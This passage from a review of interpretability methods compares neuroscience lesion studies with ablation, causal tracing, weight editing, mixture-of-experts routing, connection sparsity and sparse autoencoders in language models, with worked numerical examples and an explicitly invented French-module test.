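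| Stage | When the light silenced V1 | Detection with V1 silenced |
|---|---|---|
| First | On a third of trials | Severely impaired |
| Second | Throughout each session, for six days | Largely recovered by the first full day |
| Third | On a third of trials again | Impaired again |

Briefly silencing V1 in the third stage impaired the mice's performance, which it should not have done if a downstream area had adjusted permanently. If the adjustment had instead worn off between sessions, while V1 was active, the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly, and they didn't. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use information from V1 but can quickly switch to another source.

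The light reduced V1 firing by about 76% during long periods of silencing, so the mice may also have used the remaining V1 activity. Mice recovered substantially, though not completely, after surgical removal of V1 too. But those mice lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, which sends signals to V1, so permanent lesions can have off-target effects as well.

Even brief silencing with light may affect neurons beyond its target. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes silencing neurons in the upper layers of V1 in monkeys. Activity fell at the target, but the responses of neighbouring neurons became unstable. Some were suppressed, some responded more strongly, and others showed a mixture of both.

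Ablating a unit in an artificial network can have a similar effect by creating a combination of activities that never normally occurs. Suppose the activities of units x and y are always either 7 and 3 or 3 and 7, so they add up to 10. A later unit computes ReLU(9 − x − y), which is therefore always 0. If a researcher sets x to 0 when y is 3, the later unit's activity jumps to 6 and may disrupt a task that has nothing to do with x.

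Mean ablation reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If x is fixed at its average of 5 and y is 3, the total is 8 and the later unit's activity is 1. Replacing both x and y with values recorded together on another input keeps the total at 10. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that an observed effect may partly reflect the procedure, including where a replacement value comes from and how strongly the researcher applies it.

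### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Restoring and editing activity can also lead to different conclusions about where a function is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a language model is where the fact is stored, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and gives that answer a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the normal output of feed-forward blocks in a few adjacent layers at one token and calculate

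tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised)/(p_normal − p_noised)

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, because restoring the activity recovers half of the probability that the noise removed. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

ROME, the method used for the edits, changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If editing worked best where the fact was stored, the edits should have succeeded most at layers with a high tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

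Part of the explanation may be that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to predict. But this success is also a reason not to infer a storage site from a successful edit, since an edit could change the model's output by replacing information on its way there, at a layer that doesn't store the original fact.

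Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to be more like causal tracing, so that the edited model had to recover the right answer from a noisy input. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers trained probes to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, where the probes worked best. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads' activity made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this in a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked much better, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in them.

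But the edit was based on the same kind of activity statistics used to choose the heads, so it may have suited the other heads poorly. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often worked as well as the selected heads and nearly as well as training across all the heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five were each as effective, and the probes had not worked especially well on any of them.

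The other 19 heads were less effective, so the heads are not all interchangeable. The heads that the probes selected also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test how the model rates given answers instead of what it writes. Trained edits show what a location can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does.

Neuroscientists should have the same worry about stimulation. If stimulating an area makes a monkey look left, that area can influence eye movements, but a different pattern of stimulation elsewhere might do the same. The usual control, like Wang and Veitch's first comparison, applies one pattern to several sites. A stricter control would search for the best pattern at each site, but this is much harder in an animal than in a language model.

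### Comparing language-model errors with strokes

Another approach is to test whether damaged language models make the same kinds of errors as people with brain damage. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 410 people whose strokes had caused aphasia, a language impairment. Of these, 214 had enough data on a picture-naming test and 184 on a sentence-completion test.

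The researchers first trained simple regressions to predict damage in 24 regions of a patient's left hemisphere from the proportions of different kinds of error the patient made. For example, calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic one. In patients left out of training, the regressions explained at most 26% of the variance in damage to a region using errors from picture naming, and at most 21% using errors from sentence completion.

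They then gave the same tests to a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters while adding random noise to some weights in one of its 40 layers. Each affected weight w became w(1 + ε), where ε was a random number. Semantic errors were most common when the noise was in roughly layers 8 to 20, and damage to the first five layers had less effect. Phonemic errors were much rarer than in patients, possibly because the model produces words from tokens instead of assembling sounds.

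For each damaged version of the model, the regressions predicted a brain lesion from its errors. Fridriksson and colleagues compared the predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the average lesions of random groups of five patients.

| Test | Damaged versions compared | Similar patients matched better than random ones | Mean gain in correlation |
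|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | 1,987 | 67.1% | 0.013 |
| Sentence completion | 2,228 | 68.3% | 0.071 |

The match was better than chance, but the average gains were small. The comparison is also weak evidence about the model's internal organization, because the predicted lesion depends only on the model's errors. The regressions were fitted to the same patients who later served as matches, and patients with similar errors tend to have similar lesions. An invented list of errors resembling a patient's might therefore also beat the random groups. Testing such lists would show how much the language model itself adds.

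Fridriksson and colleagues also found that the regressions predicted damage in lower (ventral) language areas when errors were mostly semantic, and in upper (dorsal) ones when errors were mostly phonemic. They acknowledge that the regressions may reproduce a division already present in the patients. They call the study a proof of concept, and two of them own stakes in companies that hold related patents.

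The reverse comparison, which they propose as a next step, would be more informative about the model. If errors like those of one group of patients consistently came from damage to certain layers, and errors like those of another group from damage to different layers, that would be evidence of a division within the model.

### An invented test of a French module

In an invented example, a researcher finds 40 neurons in one layer of a language model that are active on French text and nearly inactive on everything else, and claims they form a French module. To test this, the researcher gives the model 1,000 questions in French, 1,000 in German and 1,000 arithmetic problems written in digits.

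Silencing means setting a neuron's activity to zero. The controls are 100 other sets of 40 neurons from the same layer, matched to the candidates for activity on French text and for the size of their output weights. Matching for activity on all text would be unfair, because some control neurons could then be silent on French.

| Intervention | French | German | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 80% |
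| Silence the 40 candidates | 45% | 86% | 79% |
| Silence 40 matched neurons (average of 100 sets) | 87% | 86% | 79% |
| Silence the 40 neurons most active on German | 88% | 50% | 79% |
| Silence the whole layer's neurons | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| Silence the whole layer's neurons, then restore the 40 candidates | 78% | 43% | 55% |

Silencing the candidates lowers the French score by 45 percentage points, compared with 3 for the matched sets. The French score therefore depends more on these neurons than on others with equal activity and output strength. The losses of one or two points on other tasks could be chance, since each score has a sampling error of about one point. Barez and colleagues' specificity score is 45/(45 + 2 + 1), or 0.94.

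The small effect on German adds little evidence of modularity, because the candidate neurons were already nearly silent on German text. Selectivity and dependence together can therefore nearly establish modularity, but only for the kinds of text on which the neurons are silent.

Silencing the German neurons has the reverse effect, which completes the double dissociation and makes it unlikely that French is simply easier to disrupt. The dissociation index is 0.36 by the measure Saha and colleagues use for subspaces. The last two rows of the table show the results of a sufficiency test. Silencing the whole layer lowers the French score by 50 points, and restoring normal activity in the 40 candidate neurons recovers 38 of them. These neurons can therefore provide most of what the layer contributes to French, as long as the other layers are working.

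Other results would support different claims. In the next table, the French score is 90% and the German score is 88% before any intervention. Silencing the whole layer lowers the French score to 40%.

| French, candidates silenced | German, candidates silenced | French, matched neurons silenced | French, candidates restored | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 86% | 87% | 78% | A functional module for French, relative to German |
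| 45% | 44% | 87% | 78% | A resource that French and German share |
| 47% | 86% | 48% | 52% | French depends on many neurons, and these 40 are not special |
| 89% | 88% | 89% | 78% | The candidates can support French, but other neurons can replace them |
| 45% | 86% | 87% | 41% | French needs the candidates, but they need other neurons in the layer |
| 89% | 88% | 89% | 41% | The candidates respond to French, with no sign that French depends on them |

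Neurons with the same sparse, selective activity could produce any of the six patterns. For the row where other neurons can replace the candidates, a useful next test would be to silence the candidates and their likely substitutes together.

Even the most favourable pattern doesn't show what the neurons do for French. They might respond to accented letters, which are common in French and rarer in German. The researcher could test this by removing the accents from the French questions and silencing the neurons again. If the model then answers almost as well as it does with the neurons intact, the neurons probably handle accents, and silencing them should also lower the model's score in Portuguese.

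## Sparse activity, experts and connections in language models

The French neurons in that example are invented, but real language models contain sparse parts that look like specialists. Most units in a feed-forward block contribute little to any one token. Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their feed-forward blocks by design, and some training methods remove most of a model's connections. Researchers have reported specialists or modules in all three cases, and several teams have recently tested such reports by ablation.

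### How much activity a model can lose

Szatkowski and colleagues measure critical sparsity, the largest share of a model's activations that can be set to zero before its performance drops by more than 1%. For each token, they ignore the activations' signs, keep the largest ones until these add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero. If four units have activations of 6, −2, 1 and 1, the total is 10, so a fraction of 0.8 keeps only the first two units and the sparsity is 50%.

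The table shows their results for the feed-forward units of Google's Gemma 3 models, averaged over nine tests. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Parameters | Critical sparsity before instruction tuning | Critical sparsity after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 59% | 63% |
| 12 billion | 69% | 79% |
| 27 billion | 74% | 84% |

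Larger models can usually lose a larger share of their activity, though this trend is less regular in the Llama and Qwen models. The share also depends on the task. In a language model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, it ranged from 51% on one test to 83% on another.

This intervention silences different units for each token. A unit that contributes almost nothing to one token may be essential for the next, so a critical sparsity of 84% doesn't mean that a model could work without 84% of its units. It also doesn't show that the 16% left active for a given token are specialized for anything.

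Ordinary training includes no reward for sparse activity. Szatkowski and colleagues cite two theories of why it appears anyway. One links it to training in large steps, and the other to flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect performance. With ReLU, for example, if a unit's input is well below zero, small changes to its weights have no effect on that token, so a network with many silent units is less sensitive to such changes. Under either theory, sparse activity would be a by-product of training, and the active units need not be specialists.

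### Neurons with a large effect on rare words

Language models have trouble with words that are rare in their training text. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that affect predictions of these words in two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. They fixed each neuron in the last feed-forward block, one at a time, at its average activity and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.69 means this probability halved.

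Most neurons had little effect. Among the influential ones, the effect generally fell with rank along a power law. Under one such law, for example, the tenth neuron would have a tenth of the effect of the first. But about 1% of neurons had larger effects than this pattern predicts, and no such group stood out for common tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, had earlier found a similar group in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The group made up 1.7% of the neurons and formed gradually during training.

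The rare-token neurons also tend to vary together, though only modestly. In the largest Pythia model, 100 of them would vary along about 72 independent directions, compared with about 89 for 100 random neurons.

Liu and colleagues conclude that rare-token neurons are specialized but distributed, with no separate clusters. Units in a feed-forward block have no positions, since reordering them changes nothing, so the researchers looked for clusters in a network whose links show how much information two neurons' activities share. This network contained only the rare-token neurons, so its Q measures whether they divide into smaller groups, and it would also be low if they formed a single close-knit group. Testing whether they are separate from the rest of the layer would require including the other neurons. *Emergent Specialization* suggests some separation, since it reports that rare-token neurons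 tend to be active with one another and not with other neurons.

These ablations are better evidence of specialization than selective activity would be, but they don't show that the neurons form a module. Liu and colleagues silenced one neuron at a time, so we don't know how much worse the model would get at common words without the whole group. Their score also ignores the direction of the change, so the group includes neurons that normally make rare tokens less likely.

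### Neurons that are active in every task

A unit can also be essential without being selective. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* describes "keystone neurons", which are highly active across general-knowledge questions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. Here a neuron is a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention blocks. The researchers recorded activity while a model answered one prompt of each kind, and selected the neurons that ranked near the top for all four. They then silenced more and more of these neurons until the model stopped working. The silenced neurons usually made up less than 0.2% of the total, and different prompts led to mostly the same set.

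The table gives results for two models with 8 billion parameters. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | General knowledge | Mathematics | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 71% | 50% | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 522 |
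| Llama 3.1 | 90 random | 71% | 49% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 | None | 82% | 94% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 | 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 | 126 random | 82% | 64% | 17.2 |

The general-knowledge test is multiple choice, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing. A score of zero suggests the model no longer gave usable answers. The Llama model could hardly predict text at all, but Qwen3 still predicted ordinary text fairly well, so part of its drop in score may be a failure to produce an answer in the right form. Losing the random neurons also lowered Qwen3's mathematics score by 30 percentage points.

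Zero is an unusual value for a highly active neuron, so the researchers also fixed the Llama model's keystone neurons at their average activity. The scores still fell to zero, even though these neurons vary little relative to their average. Small changes around a high, steady level of activity apparently carry something the model needs, as they can in brain areas with high background firing.

Every task depends on keystone neurons, so they aren't a functional module for any one task. A search for units selective for particular tasks would miss them.

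### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in a layer with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a table of weights to get a score s for each expert. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

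gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is the sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over those experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights gᵢ are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the two weights to add up to 1. The router makes a new choice for every token, and each layer has its own router.

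The designers set k in advance, so the small share of active experts is not evidence of what the experts have learned. Training also usually includes a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise a few experts would receive most of the tokens and the others would learn little. Activity within each expert is also sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity in the experts of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was at least comparable to that of ordinary models.

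### What routing patterns show

Early studies found little evidence that experts divide work by subject, with one block handling medicine and another law, as the word "expert" might suggest. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) recounts that the experts in the model Mixtral showed little specialization, while those in OpenMoE seemed to respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Reports on later models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, did find that texts from different fields used noticeably different experts.

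Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to how the router works. The router only multiplies x, a token's list of numbers, by a table of weights, so tokens with similar lists must get similar scores. Tokens with very different lists may go to different experts or to the same ones. Texts about medicine and law can therefore use different experts simply because the model already represents them differently when they reach the router.

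At a finer level, routing is harder to explain by topic. Wang and colleagues took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same model.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that an expert specializes in a collection of unrelated details. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then sorted the features of all the experts into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. Lasy and colleagues suggest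 that unrelated details can share an expert with little interference because they seldom occur together. The penalty for uneven use may also contribute to this mixing. If a training batch contains mostly legal text, the router has to spread that text over many experts to keep their use even.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They had a language model describe an expert's function from the 20 passages in which the expert's output was largest. The descriptions were often narrow, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another model could usually use them to recognize passages in which the expert was active.

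The two studies may disagree partly because they used different evidence. Lasy and colleagues studied what leads the router to choose an expert, while Herbst and colleagues began with the passages where the expert had the largest output. Those passages may not be typical of the expert's activity, just as the picture that activates a unit most may not be typical of what the unit responds to.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences in which the expert's described job should matter, and the expert was usually among the largest direct contributors to the expected word. They call this causal attribution, but they measured the expert's contribution without testing what happened when the expert was removed. Later parts of a model can compensate for a missing expert, so the word might have been almost as likely without it.

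### What happens when researchers remove experts

Engineers who want to shrink a mixture-of-experts model often delete the experts that the router uses least. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested in three models whether router use and similar statistics predict an expert's effect. They ranked experts by how often the router chose them, their average routing weight, the size of their output and how much their activity varied. At each of 200 tokens, they separately removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts and compared the changes in loss.

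In 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, none of the rankings reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. The routing weight for the particular token did weakly predict this in the last layer of OLMoE.

Redundancy helps explain why engineers can still delete experts successfully. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of the eight active experts at a token raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, equivalent to the right token becoming about 8% less likely. Almost any choice of which experts to delete would have looked harmless there. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to the right token becoming about 35% less likely. These tests removed experts at one token in one layer, so they don't show what would happen if an expert were missing throughout the model's work on a subject.

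Experts can also look unnecessary when the test text is too narrow. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, choosing the ones used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when the text also included a model's answers, because the removed experts mattered mainly once the model started to answer.

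Removing an expert sometimes has the effect its apparent specialty suggests. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert reduced the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) studies small transformers that learned to add 1 or 7. Removing the expert that received most of the +7 tokens lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points on +7 and by 6 on +1, averaged over five training runs. However, experts specialized much more in some runs than in others, perhaps because an expert that happened to receive more +7 tokens early became better at them and then received even more.

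The most thorough test of modules used Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. For each token, the model runs 8 of its 128 experts, plus one that is always on. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) chose six groups of 16 experts, which the router favoured respectively for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning. After recording their predictions, they blocked each group in every layer, which sent its tokens to other experts.

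To count as a module, a group had to do more damage to its own material than random groups of 16 experts did, and its largest effect on other material had to be at most a third of the effect on its own. Salomone and colleagues compared languages with other languages, and the other abilities with one another.

| Experts removed | Rise in loss on their own material | Upper range for random groups | Largest rise on other material |
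|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these numbers alone, though Spanish passes by only 0.002. Only Arabic passes when we account for statistical uncertainty. Removing its experts raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49.

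The other results depended on the measurement. The Spanish experts looked like a clear module on one set of texts but not on Wikipedia articles. The mathematics experts looked selective when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. But when the model had to solve the problems itself, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although the mathematics test had only 25 problems.

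Salomone and colleagues also checked their method on a Qwen3 model in which earlier researchers had found separate groups of experts for languages and tasks. They report an overlap in routing, which doesn't show that their ablation test would recognize modules in that model. The Arabic result is better evidence that the test can find a module.

Even the Arabic experts might mainly process the script, like the invented neurons that might only handle French accents. Salomone and colleagues think Arabic stands out because of its distinctive script and vocabulary. Testing the model on Persian, which uses a modified Arabic script, and on Arabic in Latin letters would help show whether these experts respond to the script or the language.

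Heavily used experts were not indispensable either. Blocking up to 32 of the experts used most for different kinds of text lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only about 11 percentage points, far less than one would expect from how heavily they were used.

### Why a penalty on connections could create modules

Removing connections can create modules in a way that reducing activity cannot. Sparse activity limits how many units respond at once, but any of them can still influence any task. A missing connection closes one path for every input. If no path leads from a group of units to the output for a task, silencing the group cannot affect that task, however active the units are during it.

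Training can encourage missing connections with a penalty on the weights:

cost = task loss + l Σ|w|^γ

Here l is the strength of the penalty and γ determines its form. Suppose two connections can produce the same result with weights of 1 and 1 or with weights of 2 and 0. When γ is 2, the penalties are 2 and 4, which favours using both connections. When γ is 0.5, they are 2 and 1.41, which favours using only one. When γ is 1, both penalties are 2, but the penalty pushes every weight towards zero equally hard, however small the weight is, so a connection that contributes little tends to disappear completely.

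A penalty on connections can favour shared parts as well as separate ones. If two tasks need the same intermediate result, calculating it once takes fewer connections than calculating it twice. We should therefore expect tasks to share the steps they have in common and use separate parts where they differ.

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind. The researchers trained 30 networks for each penalty setting. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b).

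They then estimated how much setting a given weight to zero would change each rule's output, based on the output's sensitivity to small changes in that weight. They used these estimates to calculate a score, M, which is high when most of a weight's importance falls on a single rule. Unlike Q, M reflects a weight's estimated effect on the output. In the deepest of the three blocks of hidden-layer weights, the median M was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at a strength of 1 and 0.883 at a strength of 5. Doubling the strength to 10 did not increase it further. The first block remained much less specialized, so the rules continued to share early processing. The deeper blocks were less specialized with γ at 2 than with γ at 1.

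To test whether the important weights were enough for a rule, Shi and colleagues kept the top quarter for that rule in each weight matrix and silenced the rest. The networks kept much of their accuracy on the chosen rule and lost accuracy on the others. But each rule has its own output units, and the weights leading to another rule's outputs don't affect the chosen rule, so the procedure silences them. The other rules would therefore lose accuracy however the hidden layers were organized. Removing a rule's important weights and checking whether the networks can still apply the other four rules would test modularity better.

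Shi and colleagues also reused the extracted parts without further training. They passed the output of the addition part, a + b, together with a, to the multiplication part and obtained a(a + b). With penalties of 5 or 10, this worked at least as well as the full network, which is good evidence that the parts can perform their calculations on their own. The procedure worked fairly well without a penalty too, but the parts were much larger, so the penalty mainly made them more compact.

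### Sparse connections in language models

In their November 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a much stricter limit on language models by forcing most weights to exactly zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code, they then looked for the smallest set of units that could do the task with all the others fixed at their averages. The resulting circuits were often small enough for a person to follow from input to output. Activity in these models is much less sparse than the weights, so having few connections seems to have helped more than having few active units.

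Gao and colleagues also found that ablating a circuit severely harmed the model's performance on that circuit's task. The circuits are therefore both necessary and sufficient for their tasks, but they may not be functional modules, because other tasks may need the same units. Sparser weights also make a model of a given size less capable, and the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

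Ordinary language models may have sparse dependencies even though few of their weights are zero. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, looked for the earlier activity that determines whether a given feed-forward neuron becomes active. Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, they could split the neuron's input into separate contributions from earlier neurons and attention outputs. They ranked these by how much each contribution varies:

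relevance = (alignment)² × (variance of the earlier unit's activity)

The alignment measures how strongly the earlier unit's output pushes the later neuron up or down. An earlier unit with an alignment of 2 and a variance of 0.25 has a relevance of 1, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a variance of 1 has a relevance of 0.01.

Knittel and Pfister then fixed the less relevant contributions at their averages. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, a neuron's activity stayed close to normal when only a small share of the contributions to it could still vary. When they did this for neurons in all layers at once, the models still predicted text nearly as well, as long as they didn't fix too many contributions. Neurons depended more on nearby layers than on distant ones.

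This is evidence from intervention that neurons have few important inputs, but it doesn't show that the model has separate modules. If each neuron depends on ten neurons in the layer before it, it can depend indirectly on up to 1,000 neurons three layers back. Different neurons can also rely on different inputs, leaving the model as a whole thoroughly connected. The ranking may miss inputs that matter only occasionally, because a unit that is active on one token in 10,000 usually has low variance.

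The small networks show that a penalty on connections can separate functions, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary language models. Shi and colleagues chose five known rules and gave each its own outputs. A language model, however, uses the same outputs for everything it writes, and nobody has a complete list of its tasks. Also, developers usually train large models with weight decay, which acts much like the penalty with γ = 2, the form that produced less specialization in the small networks. A more direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in the penalty, choose candidate modules in advance and compare the effects of removing them.

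## Sparsity imposed by the analyst: sparse autoencoders

Unlike a penalty on connections, which changes the network itself, a sparse autoencoder leaves the trained model as it is and describes its activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers have found directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology, for example. But they required the description to be sparse before they looked at any activity, so its sparsity does not show that the model itself consists of sparse, specialized parts.

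### Superposition

The main reason for using sparse autoencoders is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. It proposes that a network can represent more features than it has units, because each feature has its own direction in activity space instead of its own unit. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French. The state of a layer with n units is then

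x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the fs are the feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all of the as are zero for any one input.

For example, two units can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the state by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the state is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

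Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer with 2,304 units, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so thousands of extra features can fit with little interference.

Under this hypothesis, single units are hard to interpret. In the example, the first unit's activity changes with all three features, so it would seem to respond to unrelated things. The hypothesis is a claim about the model and could be false. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the directions, assuming that something like the hypothesis is true.

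### Encode, keep a few, reconstruct

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. It processes a recorded state x in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a table of weights and adds constants, which gives a score for each direction in the list: W_enc x + b_enc.
2. A function f sets most of these scores to zero. The remaining list of activities is z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).
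3. The decoder multiplies each activity by its direction and adds up the results: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the average of

loss = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λΣ|zⱼ|

over many recorded states. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its strength. Olshausen and Field's model of the visual cortex had a similar cost, but it searched for the best activities for each image, whereas an encoder calculates them in one pass.

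Suppose the list contains the three directions from the example and the state is (2, 0). Activities of 2, 0 and 0 reconstruct it exactly. So do activities of 3, 1 and 1, because the three directions cancel out when they have equal strength. Training favours the first description only because its penalty is smaller, at 2λ rather than 5λ.

Newer designs often replace the penalty with a direct limit. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so k is only the average number kept per input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction.

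### Sparsity as a setting

In their main experiments, Korznikov and colleagues used a list of 73,728 directions and set the average number of active ones to 160, or about 0.2%. They also tried settings from 80 to 320. Reporting that the model uses only 0.2% of its features at a time would just restate the 0.2% setting. The same is true of reporting that k of n units are active in a network designed to keep k on.

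Accurate reconstruction can be misleading, because a sparse description can also fit random data. For example, if 360 directions from the origin of a plane are spaced one degree apart, every point on the plane lies within half a degree of one of them. A single active direction can therefore describe any point with an error below 1% of its distance from the origin. Lists of directions for language models cover their much larger spaces far less densely, but their accuracy should still be compared with the accuracy achieved on data that lack the supposed structure.

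Such comparisons can detect structure in data. In a test with artificial data, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct sums of a few fixed directions than to reconstruct random noise with the same mean and spread. However, this difference doesn't show that the autoencoders found the right directions.

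### Recovering known features

To test whether autoencoders find the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial states from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added together an average of 20 of them for each state, with varying strengths. They then trained four designs and gave each the correct list length and the correct average number of active directions. They measured reconstruction with

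explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the states)

and recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one.

When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a hierarchical design, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% from the same data, so the data contained enough information to identify the features, and the other designs learned different descriptions.

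In a more realistic version, the most common feature could appear in about one state in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds very little to the average error.

The result is slightly better than the 7–9% figure suggests, because the most common 8% of features in this experiment account for about 55% of all the times that any feature is active. An autoencoder that finds only these still describes much of what happens on a typical input. But a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception, could miss it completely with no sign of the omission in the reconstruction score.

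The artificial features also occurred independently, whereas real ones are often related, so Korznikov and colleagues tried a separate benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best. BatchTopK, limited to 20 active features, explained 80% of the variance, but its closest matches to the true features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.32.

### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder could do on these tests if it kept some of its random starting values. They recorded states from the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained each version of the autoencoder on 500 million tokens.

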